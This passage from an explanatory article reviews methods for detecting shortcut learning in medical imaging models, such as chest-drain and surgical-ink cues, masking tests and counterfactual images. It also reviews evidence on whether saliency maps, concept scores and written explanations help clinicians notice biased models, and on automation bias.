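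### Are the drain-free cases just harder?

Undrained pneumothoraces are often smaller, so an expert should try to compare cases of similar size. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) did this using only small pneumothoraces. Most of the models did well on patients with a chest tube, but none did better than chance on patients without a tube when the researchers trained only a simple classifier on the models' fixed features.

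The researchers also trained the models to outline the pneumothorax. After fine-tuning, the best model's outlines overlapped poorly with the correct ones, scoring 0.31 out of 1 in cases without a tube and 0.25 in cases with one. If the cases without a tube had been harder to see, their outlines should have been worse too, so the tubes are a more likely explanation for the difference in diagnosis.

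Some models pass the test. The model in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) did about as well on patients without chest tubes as overall, while the AUROC of the other models compared dropped by 5.3% to 8.8%. When the team used its software to search 20,000 past chest X-ray studies, a radiologist confirmed nine pneumothoraces that the original reports had missed. The test checks only the cue that the expert labelled, though some software can suggest other groups to compare.

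### Adding the cue to clean images

Adding a cue to an image avoids the problem of comparing different patients, since everything else in the image stays the same. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, define a measure of the effect called the spurious score. The target class is the diagnosis that goes with the cue in the training data. The expert takes images that the model does not put in the target class, adds the cue to them and calculates

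spurious score = images that switch to the target class / all images tested.

Adebayo and colleagues planted cues in training images to create models with known shortcuts. In one case, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They trained other models on images with stripes or a blurred background. They called a model "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for any cue, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every cue and every class.

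Real shortcuts can fall between these cut-offs. In Winkler's study, surgical ink must have switched the melanoma detector's answer on at least 41 of the 90 moles it had correctly called harmless, giving a spurious score of at least 0.46. By Adebayo and colleagues' standard, the detector would be neither spurious nor normal, but no dermatologist would accept so many false alarms. A clinic should therefore base the score it will tolerate on the harm a switched answer would do.

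An expert can run the test with an image editor and the platform's ordinary prediction page. About 30 images are enough for a first check. If no predicted label changes, the cue probably changes the label in fewer than 10% of images. The expert should also check how much the model's confidence changes, because a cue can move many patients' predictions close to the threshold without changing their labels.

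The main danger in pasting a suspected cue, such as a tag, into an image is that the model's prediction may change because of the editing rather than the cue. The pasted tag may have sharp edges or cover something important. To check for this, the expert can paste an unrelated patch of the same size in the same place, much as researchers did with 1,000 random patches in a COVID-19 study. If the predictions change just as often with the unrelated patch, the tag doesn't explain the change.

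A low score can also mislead. A drain drawn in an image editor may look so unlike a real one that a model which relies on real drains does not respond to it. An expert could check this by training a small model to detect real drains and seeing whether it also detects the drawn ones.

Where possible, it is better to add the cue in the clinic than on a computer, as Winkler's team did by photographing the same lesions before and after marking them. This can also work for cues that nobody can see. For example, the Leicester team could photograph the same eyes with enhanced depth imaging switched on and off. If the model answered "drusen" more often with the setting on, that would be good evidence of the hypothetical shortcut, even if the photographs looked identical to a doctor. Chest drains can't be tested this way, since nobody would insert one just to test a model.

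### Covering the part that should matter

If a model can still diagnose a lung disease after someone covers the lungs, it may be relying on a shortcut. An expert can run this test without suspecting a particular cue, as long as they know where in the image the evidence should be.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, tried this on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and 1,345 eye photographs from Chákṣu, a glaucoma collection. They started with a network pretrained on everyday photographs and fine-tuned one model on the full images and one on each of four masked versions. Two versions hid the lungs or the optic disc, and the other two hid everything else. In each pair, one mask followed the outline of the lungs or disc, and the other was a rectangle around it.

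Networks trained and tested on X-rays with the lungs hidden behind a rectangle still had an AUROC of 0.74 for pneumonia. For effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, the score was at least 0.85 with every kind of mask. Masked X-rays may still reveal a patient's age and sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Simple models given only this information scored 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion, so the networks must have used other information too.

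The models trained on full X-rays did better when the researchers hid the lungs than when they showed only the lungs. When the lungs were cut out along their outline and shown alone, these models scored close to or below chance for three of the five conditions. The models trained on images with the lungs hidden scored between 0.51 and 0.63 on complete X-rays from the NIH. The cues they had learned apparently did not carry over to another collection, although the change from masked to complete images may also have lowered their scores.

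To find out whether the masked images still contained real signs of disease, the team showed 75 X-rays to a radiology resident with five years of experience. In the images without lungs, the resident found only two of 35 cases of disease. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when a mask covers only the lungs. This supports the suspicion that the networks were using something medically irrelevant. But only one person read the images, and the resident also found the complete images difficult without knowing the direction of the X-ray. Networks can also use real signs of disease that people cannot see.

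A mask that follows an organ's outline still shows the organ's shape. If the lungs are masked, fluid around them (an effusion) can change the shape of the masked area or lie just outside it, so a model could detect the effusion even with the lungs completely hidden. A rectangular mask hides the outline, but if it fits closely around the organ, its size can still reveal information about the organ.

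A mask's outline can affect a model's score, as it did with the eye models. With the optic disc hidden, their AUROC was 0.58 with an outline mask and 0.44 with a rectangle, both near the 0.5 expected by chance, which suggested that the models were sound. With only the disc visible, the AUROC was higher with the outline (0.78) than with the rectangle (0.64). The outline reveals the disc's size, which is not in itself a sign of glaucoma, unlike the cup-to-disc ratio (the size of the disc's central hollow relative to the whole). When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in only the glaucoma photographs, the AUROC of the model trained on outlined discs rose to 1.0.

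That model had therefore learned to use the size of the visible area. A model trained on complete photographs might not, because the edge of the disc is less distinct in them. Still, the experiment shows that a model can look at the right part of an image and use the wrong feature of it.

An expert could avoid both problems by placing a rectangle large enough to cover the biggest disc on every image, keeping its size the same throughout. At ten seconds per image, masking all 813 of the Leicester team's photographs would take a little over two hours. The expert could then upload the masked copies to the same platform, keep the same division by patient and train a second model.

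The second model's score shows whether the dataset contains other information that predicts the diagnosis, but not whether the original model uses it. Running the original model on masked images is a more direct test, but it was never trained on images with a black rectangle and may respond to them unpredictably.

A model can also perform well on masked images because it uses real signs of disease outside the masked area. Sourget and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models detected glaucoma well without the optic disc. Glaucoma also damages nerve fibres in the surrounding retina, so those models may have used that damage. An ophthalmologist would know to mask this area too, or to treat the result with caution.

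### When the suspected cue is age or race

Some suspected cues, such as a patient's age, can't be added to an X-ray or covered up. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) developed a test for such cues in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They gave a diagnostic network a second task, predicting the patient's age, and adjusted the training so that the network encoded age more strongly or more weakly. They trained five models at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125. If the models that encode age more strongly also perform more unequally across age groups, age is probably acting as a shortcut.

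The researchers first tested the method on models that detect effusion in the NIH's X-rays, where patients with an effusion were on average about three years older than the others. Age encoding correlated weakly with unequal performance, at 0.22, but the correlation was statistically significant. It rose to 0.67 when they removed images to widen the age gap to 11 years, and was not significant when they removed images to close the gap. The method therefore responded as it should when the researchers changed the strength of the shortcut.

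As in Sharma's work on eye disease, the amount of age information in a model was a poor predictor of how much age affected its performance. Brown and colleagues compared models that encoded age about equally strongly. Performance differed by about 47% per decade of age in models trained on the data with the wide age gap, and by 1.6% in models trained on the balanced data.

Race appeared to act as a shortcut in models that detect an enlarged heart, with a correlation of 0.47. Some of the alternative models were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

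The results were less clear for a model that diagnoses skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it missed more acne in older patients. But the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant, so Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the cause. Acne may look different in older people, or the model may have had too few examples of it. The evidence against a shortcut is weak, though, because 0.18 is only slightly below the 0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

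This method requires code, 125 training runs and the age of every patient. A domain expert on a no-code platform could try a simpler version. They would choose training images so that sick and healthy patients have similar ages, train a second model on those images, and compare the two models' errors by age. In the effusion experiment, balancing the data this way made the models fairer and left their average AUROC at 0.88.

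### Image pairs that change the prediction

Counterfactual images can help an expert who has no particular cue in mind. These are pictures altered to change the model's prediction while staying realistic and close to the originals. As in the COVID-19 study, a specialist trains an image generator to make them, and doctors then describe what changed.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this method to audit five systems, including two smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes (*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*; final version published as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, 2023). They trained ten generators, one for each system on each of two image collections. Each generator made two versions of each photograph, one that the system classified as benign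 and one that it classified as malignant. Comparing these two versions is safer than comparing either with the original, because any flaw that the generator adds to all its images will appear in both.

Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these images in random order, without knowing which version the system considered malignant. They first chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then described the differences in their own words.

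Many of the differences were medically sensible. All five systems responded to the darkness of the lesion, and several to the number of colours in it or to an irregular network of pigment. The dermatologists also identified features of the surrounding skin that doctors don't normally use to diagnose melanoma, such as hair, fine grooves and an overall pink tint. In photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying device for examining skin, hair usually shifted the systems' predictions towards benign. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin made all five systems more likely to predict cancer. The dermatologists could not tell whether this came from the patient's skin tone or the lighting, but either could harm patients with dark skin.

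DeGrave and colleagues then tested the pink tint directly by shifting the colours of 20,260 real photographs. Making the photographs pinker lowered one system's melanoma score by as much as 0.17 on average and raised the score from one of the smartphone apps, consistent with the dermatologists' notes. An expert could make the same change with an ordinary photo editor. Generated images are therefore most useful for finding possible cues, which the expert can then check by adding them to real images.

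A subtle change can greatly affect the prediction and still go unnoticed, so how often the dermatologists mentioned a feature is not a reliable guide to its importance. The dermatologists could also describe only patterns they had words for. The generators reveal little about cues that are rare in the images, such as colour patches.

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues made the changes easier to interpret by showing them one at a time. Their generator separated an image into attributes, and software selected the ones that most affected the model's prediction. A panel then watched each attribute increase and decrease. The panel included machine-learning engineers, social scientists and, depending on the images, an ophthalmologist or a chest radiologist.

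The team applied the method to eight tasks. One task, finding cataracts in photographs of the eye, served as a check, and the method correctly picked out the spokes and dimmer red reflection that doctors look for. In a model that predicts low haemoglobin from similar photographs, one attribute the method found was thicker eyeliner. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected the model was using make-up as a sign of age and sex. In chest X-rays, image exposure affected whether the model classified the image as abnormal. The panel suspected this was because sicker patients are X-rayed with portable machines, which produce more variable images.

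Interpreting some findings required knowledge of how the clinic had collected its data. A pale ring around the cornea made a model less likely to predict poorly controlled diabetes. This was surprising because the ring becomes more common with age, and blood sugar also tends to rise with age. The panel noted that the photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained may have been unusually healthy. A clinician who had worked in such a programme might think of this explanation sooner than an engineer would.

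The panel's explanations were only hypotheses, and some did not fit the model's behaviour. In a model that predicts race from chest X-rays, a higher collarbone made the prediction "Black" less likely. High collarbones are typical of bedside X-rays, and Black patients in the United States are hospitalised more often, so the panel had expected the opposite. An unusual mix of patients in the training data might explain the result. In other cases, the panel could see a change clearly but could not describe it or suggest a reason.

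Both audits needed large image collections and engineers to build the generators. DeGrave and colleagues trained generators on as few as 889 photographs, but considered a set of 282 too small. Lang and colleagues warn that their method needs a lot of data and computing power and works best on standardised images such as X-rays.

Newer generators may make such images easier to produce. Havaei's *PRISM* describes a system that uses language to guide changes to X-rays, for instance to show how a patient's X-ray would look without a particular disease. A radiologist might one day use a similar system to remove a drain but leave the pneumothorax. But a generator trained on X-rays in which the two usually appear together could remove both, so the radiologist would have to check each image before using it to test a model.

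## Do explanations help people notice a shortcut?

Explanations can help people confirm a visible shortcut that they already suspect, but there is little evidence that they help people notice one they don't suspect. An explanation here is extra output meant to show what led to a prediction, such as a coloured overlay on an X-ray. If explanations worked as hoped, an expert would not have to think of a possible shortcut before testing for it. A radiologist would see the overlay highlight a hospital tag, know that the tag has nothing to do with pneumonia, and reject the model. Some trials have found that explanations improve clinicians' diagnoses, but that doesn't mean the clinicians could tell when a model was using a shortcut.

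### Pixels, concepts and training examples

A saliency map gives every pixel of an image a number. In the simplest version, the number is

saliency of pixel p = |∂F / ∂x_p|

where F is the model's score for a diagnosis and x_p is the brightness of the pixel. It measures how much the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker. These maps are noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. Grad-CAM, the most common method in medical studies, works from one of the network's last layers, where the image has shrunk to a coarse grid. If the grid is 7 by 7, the map has only 49 cells to cover a whole chest X-ray.

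A saliency map shows which part of an image the model may rely on, but not which feature of that part it uses. A bright patch over the lungs could mean that the model detects pneumonia, or that it detects how sharp the scanner made the lungs look.

Concept scores start from a feature that the user names. To test whether a model uses hospital tags, the user collects images with tags and images without them. Software then trains a simple classifier to separate the two groups inside one of the network's layers, and the classifier's weights give a direction v that stands for "tag". For each image, the software calculates

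sensitivity = ∇F(h) · v

where h is the network's internal representation of the image. A positive number means that making the representation more tag-like would raise the score for the diagnosis. In the best-known method, TCAV, the concept score is the share of a class's images with a positive sensitivity. The calculation needs access to the inside of the network, which a no-code platform may not provide.

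The third approach looks for the training images that most affected a prediction. The direct way to find them would be to remove each training image in turn and retrain the model, which would take far too long. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

influence = −∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(train)

Here ℓ is the model's error on an image, ∇ℓ is how that error changes with the model's weights, and H describes the curvature of the total training error. A large value, positive or negative, means that counting the training image more heavily in training would noticeably change the error on the test image. The user sees only a ranked list of training images, which a doctor can judge without knowing the formula. If all the top images for a tagged X-ray also had tags, the doctor might become suspicious.

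### Wolves in the snow

Two demonstrations did much to raise hopes that explanations could reveal shortcuts. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues presented a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Their method, LIME, which hides parts of a picture and measures how the prediction changes, highlighted the snow. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used saliency maps to show that a classifier recognised some horses by a source tag printed on the photographs.

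Ribeiro's team had chosen the training pictures so that the wolves would be in snow, so they knew what the explanation ought to show. Adebayo and colleagues argue that explanations have often succeeded when somebody already knew or suspected the cue, as in this case, and that users have struggled to diagnose faults without such a hint. In their own 2020 study, saliency maps could reveal a model's reliance on a planted background that the researchers already knew about, but ordinary users had trouble using the maps to find faulty models.

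The difficulty is not limited to neural networks. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people had trouble finding the mistakes of a simple model that predicts house prices, even though they could see the exact weight it gave to each feature.

### A tag, stripes and a blur

To study unknown cues, Adebayo and colleagues used the models they had trained with a planted tag, stripes or blur, along with models that relied on none of these cues. Each model estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, graded knee arthritis or identified a dog's breed.

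The researchers compared saliency maps using a standard measure of visual similarity. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the range of scores across four saliency methods for the hand X-rays.

| Situation | Maps compared | Better result | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | The shortcut model's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map that marks only the cue | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
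| Unknown cue | The shortcut model's and the sound model's maps of an image without the cue | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | The shortcut model's and the sound model's maps of an image with the cue | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The maps marked the tag when the image contained one, but they failed to mark the blur, even though the researchers knew exactly where it was. This matters for medical images because scanners leave differences in sharpness and contrast, which are more like a blur than a tag.

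The second row represents an expert who doesn't know about the tag and looks at X-rays without one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this person. Their figures leave some doubt, because three of the four methods scored below 0.4 for the tag, which counts as weak similarity and means the shortcut model's maps looked different from the sound model's. But an expert who has trained only one model has no sound model to compare it with, and a difference in the maps would not show that the tag is the problem.

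False alarms are the more worrying result for a clinic. When the researchers gave a sound model an X-ray with a tag, the saliency map often highlighted the tag too, although it had almost no effect on the model's answers. A doctor who sees a highlighted chest drain therefore can't conclude that the model uses drains without running an experiment, such as adding a drain to X-rays that don't have one.

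Guided Backprop marked the tag best, but it also produced the most similar maps for sound and faulty models. An expert who chose a method because its maps looked clear and sensible could easily learn little from them about the particular model.

Concept scores had fewer false alarms. They detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but detected the blur poorly. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores could not distinguish the shortcut models from the sound ones. Software that proposes concepts automatically, by cutting images into segments, isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

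The lists of training images could even be falsely reassuring. One common check is whether the most influential images belong to the same class as the test image. The shortcut models did better on this check than the sound ones because the cue linked images of the same class. The researchers could find the tag by starting from a tagged X-ray and looking for tags among the listed images, but a person would need a reason to do that.

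Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users who want to check a suspected tag with a saliency map to choose images that have the tag and map the score for the diagnosis that goes with it. A map of an image without the tag, or of the score for another diagnosis, may show nothing unusual.

### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, because similarity scores can't show what people would conclude from an explanation. The participants included 30 machine-learning researchers, 21 practitioners and 52 people unfamiliar with machine learning. About half of all participants had trained a machine-learning model before.

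The participants judged models that identify dog breeds. The researchers randomly split them into two groups and warned only one about possible spurious cues. Participants saw a model's predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
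|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

An asterisk marks a result the researchers reported as statistically significant. They compared average ratings with those of the group that saw no explanation, so a result can be significant even when the medians are equal.

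Without a warning, people who saw no explanation rated the shortcut model 4, and those who saw one rated it 3. Explanations therefore made people more cautious, but a 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Influential training images also lowered the sound model's rating to 3, so they seem to have made people doubt both models equally. Saliency maps and concept scores did better, because people who saw them still rated the sound model 4. Some participants may have noticed that something was wrong with the shortcut model, but not clearly enough to advise against using it.

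A warning led people to reject the shortcut model only if they also had concept scores. With saliency maps they still rated it 3, and with no explanation they rated it 4, which was higher than their rating of the sound model. Concept scores have an advantage here because somebody must name a cue before the software can score it, so the participant only has to judge whether that cue should matter.

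The study did not test medical expertise. Most people know that a dog's breed has nothing to do with a printed tag, so special knowledge would have helped little. A radiologist might do better with X-rays by knowing which parts of the image are relevant, or worse by finding a medical reason for whatever the map highlights.

### Maps designed to give the answer away

People with machine-learning experience can also struggle with saliency maps. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked such people to compare two models that were supposed to detect buses and trains. One model was sound, but the other was trained on mislabelled photographs of cars, vans and trucks, so in effect it detected the wrong vehicles. Participants studied 32 examples and then judged which model was more likely to be right on each of 12 new pictures.

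Participants chose correctly 67.8% of the time without explanations, 48.9% with SmoothGrad maps throughout, and 80.0% with the maps only while studying the examples. Neither result with maps differed significantly from the result without explanations after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The researchers also drew artificial maps by simple rules that made the answer almost obvious. Even these raised accuracy only to 75.6%, and that increase was not significant either.

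The artificial maps helped people describe the fault. About 42% of those who saw them mentioned that one model reacted to cars, compared with 17% of those who saw no maps. Many apparently noticed the problem but did not use that knowledge to make better choices.

In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's answer. There was a simple pattern: pictures the model had classified as containing no bus or train kept that answer. Of the participants without explanations, 83% noticed this, compared with 12.5% of those with ordinary saliency maps. People who had a map for every picture tended to interpret each map by itself and look less for patterns across pictures, which can make a shortcut harder to find.

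The study was small, and most of its averages were uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. The model's faults also came from bad labels rather than a spurious cue, and Im and colleagues did not test whether maps help people notice shortcuts.

### 457 clinicians and a biased model

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised test of whether such a review protects patients. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the test.

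The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each reviewed up to nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. They saw the first two cases without AI and the next six with a model's predictions. The model was a standard one for three of those six cases and a deliberately biased one for the other three. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

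*Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, the study's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists a biased model for each diagnosis. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team meant the explanations to be obvious and expected clinicians to see that the model was behaving incorrectly and ignore it.

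| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the loss (the figures in the table are rounded), but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps may have helped a little, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave a clear loss. The biased model lowered accuracy mostly by leading clinicians to diagnose conditions that the patients didn't have.

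Many participants had no reason to look for a fault. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. The participants were also not radiologists, who might have understood the heatmaps better, and they completed the study online rather than on a ward.

Jabbour's team measured accuracy, which is only an indirect sign of whether anyone noticed the shortcut. A clinician might have found the heatmap strange and still given the prediction some weight. Another might have ignored the prediction because the laboratory results suggested a different diagnosis, without seeing anything wrong with the model. The study shows that heatmaps did not reliably protect diagnostic accuracy, but it does not show how many clinicians could have named the cue if asked what was wrong.

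### One patient at a time

The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw one patient at a time, which makes a pattern across patients hard to notice. An 84-year-old with respiratory failure may well have pneumonia, so a high score from the age-biased model would look reasonable and might be correct. An auditor could sort several hundred patients by age and see the scores jump at 80, without needing a heatmap.

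Clinicians who see a model's results one at a time can miss how poorly it performs overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a commercial system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed it before anybody tested it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, its AUROC was 0.63, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had received its alerts every day without recognising this. Nobody has shown that a shortcut caused the poor performance.

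This limits what a pilot trial can reveal. Suppose a hospital lets 20 doctors try a pneumothorax model for a month, on 50 patients each, and asks them to report anything suspicious. If one patient in 50 has a pneumothorax but no drain, each doctor would see about one such patient. If the model relied on drains and missed 12 of these 20 patients, most of the doctors who saw a mistake would have seen only one, which they could put down to a difficult X-ray. Pooling the 20 cases would show that the model missed 60% of the pneumothorax patients without drains.

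A pilot could even report that the model helps. Suppose a model works well for 90% of patients but uses a shortcut that misleads it for the other 10%, and that Jabbour's results with heatmaps apply to the two groups. The average change in clinicians' accuracy would be

0.9 × 4.4 − 0.1 × 9.1 ≈ +3.1 points.

The average would stay positive until the shortcut misled the model for about a third of patients, so a hospital that looked only at the average would approve the model. These figures come from written cases and might differ on a real ward.

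Doctors may also ignore the model, in which case the pilot provides little evidence about it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a live trial in which 45 emergency doctors received accurate predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps and did not change their diagnoses. A shortcut in that model would have done no visible harm during the trial.

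A pilot is a useful safeguard if someone compares the model's predictions with confirmed diagnoses and runs subgroup tests for likely cues, such as drains. Doctors can do this without machine-learning training, but they would be auditing the model rather than just using it. Jabbour likewise called for researchers to look for biased behaviour before deployment.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Sánchez reviews the clearest measurement of it, an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

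| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion. The experiment exaggerates the everyday danger in some ways, since nearly a third of the 40 suggestions were wrong and no patient's care depended on the answers. The result is still relevant to shortcuts, because a model that relies on one can be right for a long time before it is used on patients for whom the cue fails, and by then its users may have stopped checking.

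A shortcut can also make a model miss a condition. The drain-reading model would miss a patient with an untreated pneumothorax, so the doctor would get no warning or highlighted area to question. Sánchez describes a small study of this kind of error, in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Apparently, they searched less effectively because nothing prompted them to look.

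Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked with a language model. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. In another experiment, wrong advice was about as harmful when doctors thought it came from AI as when they thought it came from a human expert. The problem may therefore be more about how people use advice when they are unsure than about AI.

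### Heatmaps or words?

Jabbour's team suggested that clinicians might find written explanations more helpful than heatmaps. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fool Me Once?* with 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays: 20 with only the AI's suggested finding, 20 with the finding and a heatmap, 20 with the finding and a written explanation, and 20 with all three. The researchers selected the cases so that the AI was right 70% of the time.

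The doctors in the study liked the written explanations best and the heatmaps least. They thought the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the accuracy was the same. Across all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference to how well the doctors did. But when the AI was wrong, doctors with only a written explanation were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those with both kinds, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with only a heatmap.

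Three radiologists had rated how medically correct each explanation was. Good explanations helped when the AI was right but did harm when it was wrong, because they made the false suggestion more convincing. Poor explanations helped people reject wrong suggestions but also made them doubt correct ones. When the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the suggestion, people who saw both text and a heatmap were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. This is the best evidence here that a visibly bad explanation can lead a clinician to reject a bad prediction.

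A model's explanation may not reveal that it used a shortcut. Kayser and colleagues distinguish a correct explanation, which is medically accurate, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. Their model learned to write explanations from real radiology reports. A model trained this way could base its answer on the hospital's tag in the image but describe a cloudy patch in the lung, as a radiologist would. If the patient did have a cloudy patch, the explanation would be correct but would hide the shortcut.

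When a model relies on a shortcut, its diagnosis can be correct even though the heatmap highlights something irrelevant. A clinician who cares only about the current patient would do best to accept the diagnosis, but an auditor would want to know why the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant. The explanations that lead to the best diagnoses are therefore not necessarily the best for finding faults in the model.

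### Do better diagnoses count as evidence?

Some recent trials have found that explanations clearly help. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases each. Those who received a diagnosis from GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received GPT-4's standard answer. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the comparison of formats is still useful.

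Part of the step-by-step format's benefit may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step, and in 75% when it gave its standard answer. The step-by-step format still came out ahead after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference statistically. But when they used only the cases in which the AI was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the format had no significant effect. This second analysis left out many of the cases in which AI could have made the most difference.

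How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis is more relevant to detecting shortcuts. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the standard answer. The cases were not identical, but these rates give no sign that detailed reasoning helped radiologists catch mistakes. Radiologists did much worse with a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, following its wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases.

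Explanations have also helped dermatologists. In Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues' *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 skin lesions with an AI's predictions, then diagnosed them again with explanations added. The explanations named features that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma and marked where they appeared. Average accuracy, with melanomas and harmless moles counted equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Because everyone saw the same lesions again, some of the gain may have come from the second look.

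These explanations are easy to check because they use the dermatologist's own vocabulary. But the researchers trained the system to use that vocabulary on images that dermatologists had annotated with features of melanomas and moles. Because the explanations can include only those features, they can't show that the system relied on surgical ink or a ruler. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% on the internal test images to 76.9% on external ones. A standard network's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.1%, so the ability to explain its answers gave the system no advantage on external images.

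Other trials with favourable results can't show whether explanations help people notice faults, because those trials included no faults. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped clinicians, but the clinicians saw only correct advice. In such a study, an explanation that makes people trust the AI more will always look beneficial.

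The broadest evidence comes from the 2026 review by Ud Din and colleagues, which covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging models. Thirty-seven of the studies used saliency maps or similar methods. Of the 34 studies that directly measured diagnostic decisions, 23 reported an improvement. However, the typical study had only ten clinicians, and the reviewers judged about 60% of the studies to have a high risk of bias.

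When people do better with an AI that explains its predictions than they do alone, the improvement may come from the predictions rather than the explanations. In one of the more reliable studies, 35 neurosurgeons interpreting brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. In another, with 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and made diagnoses less accurate.

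Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they made the problem worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the negative studies, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong. The two studies in which explanations helped had designed them to make clinicians question the AI, for example by presenting arguments for competing diagnoses.

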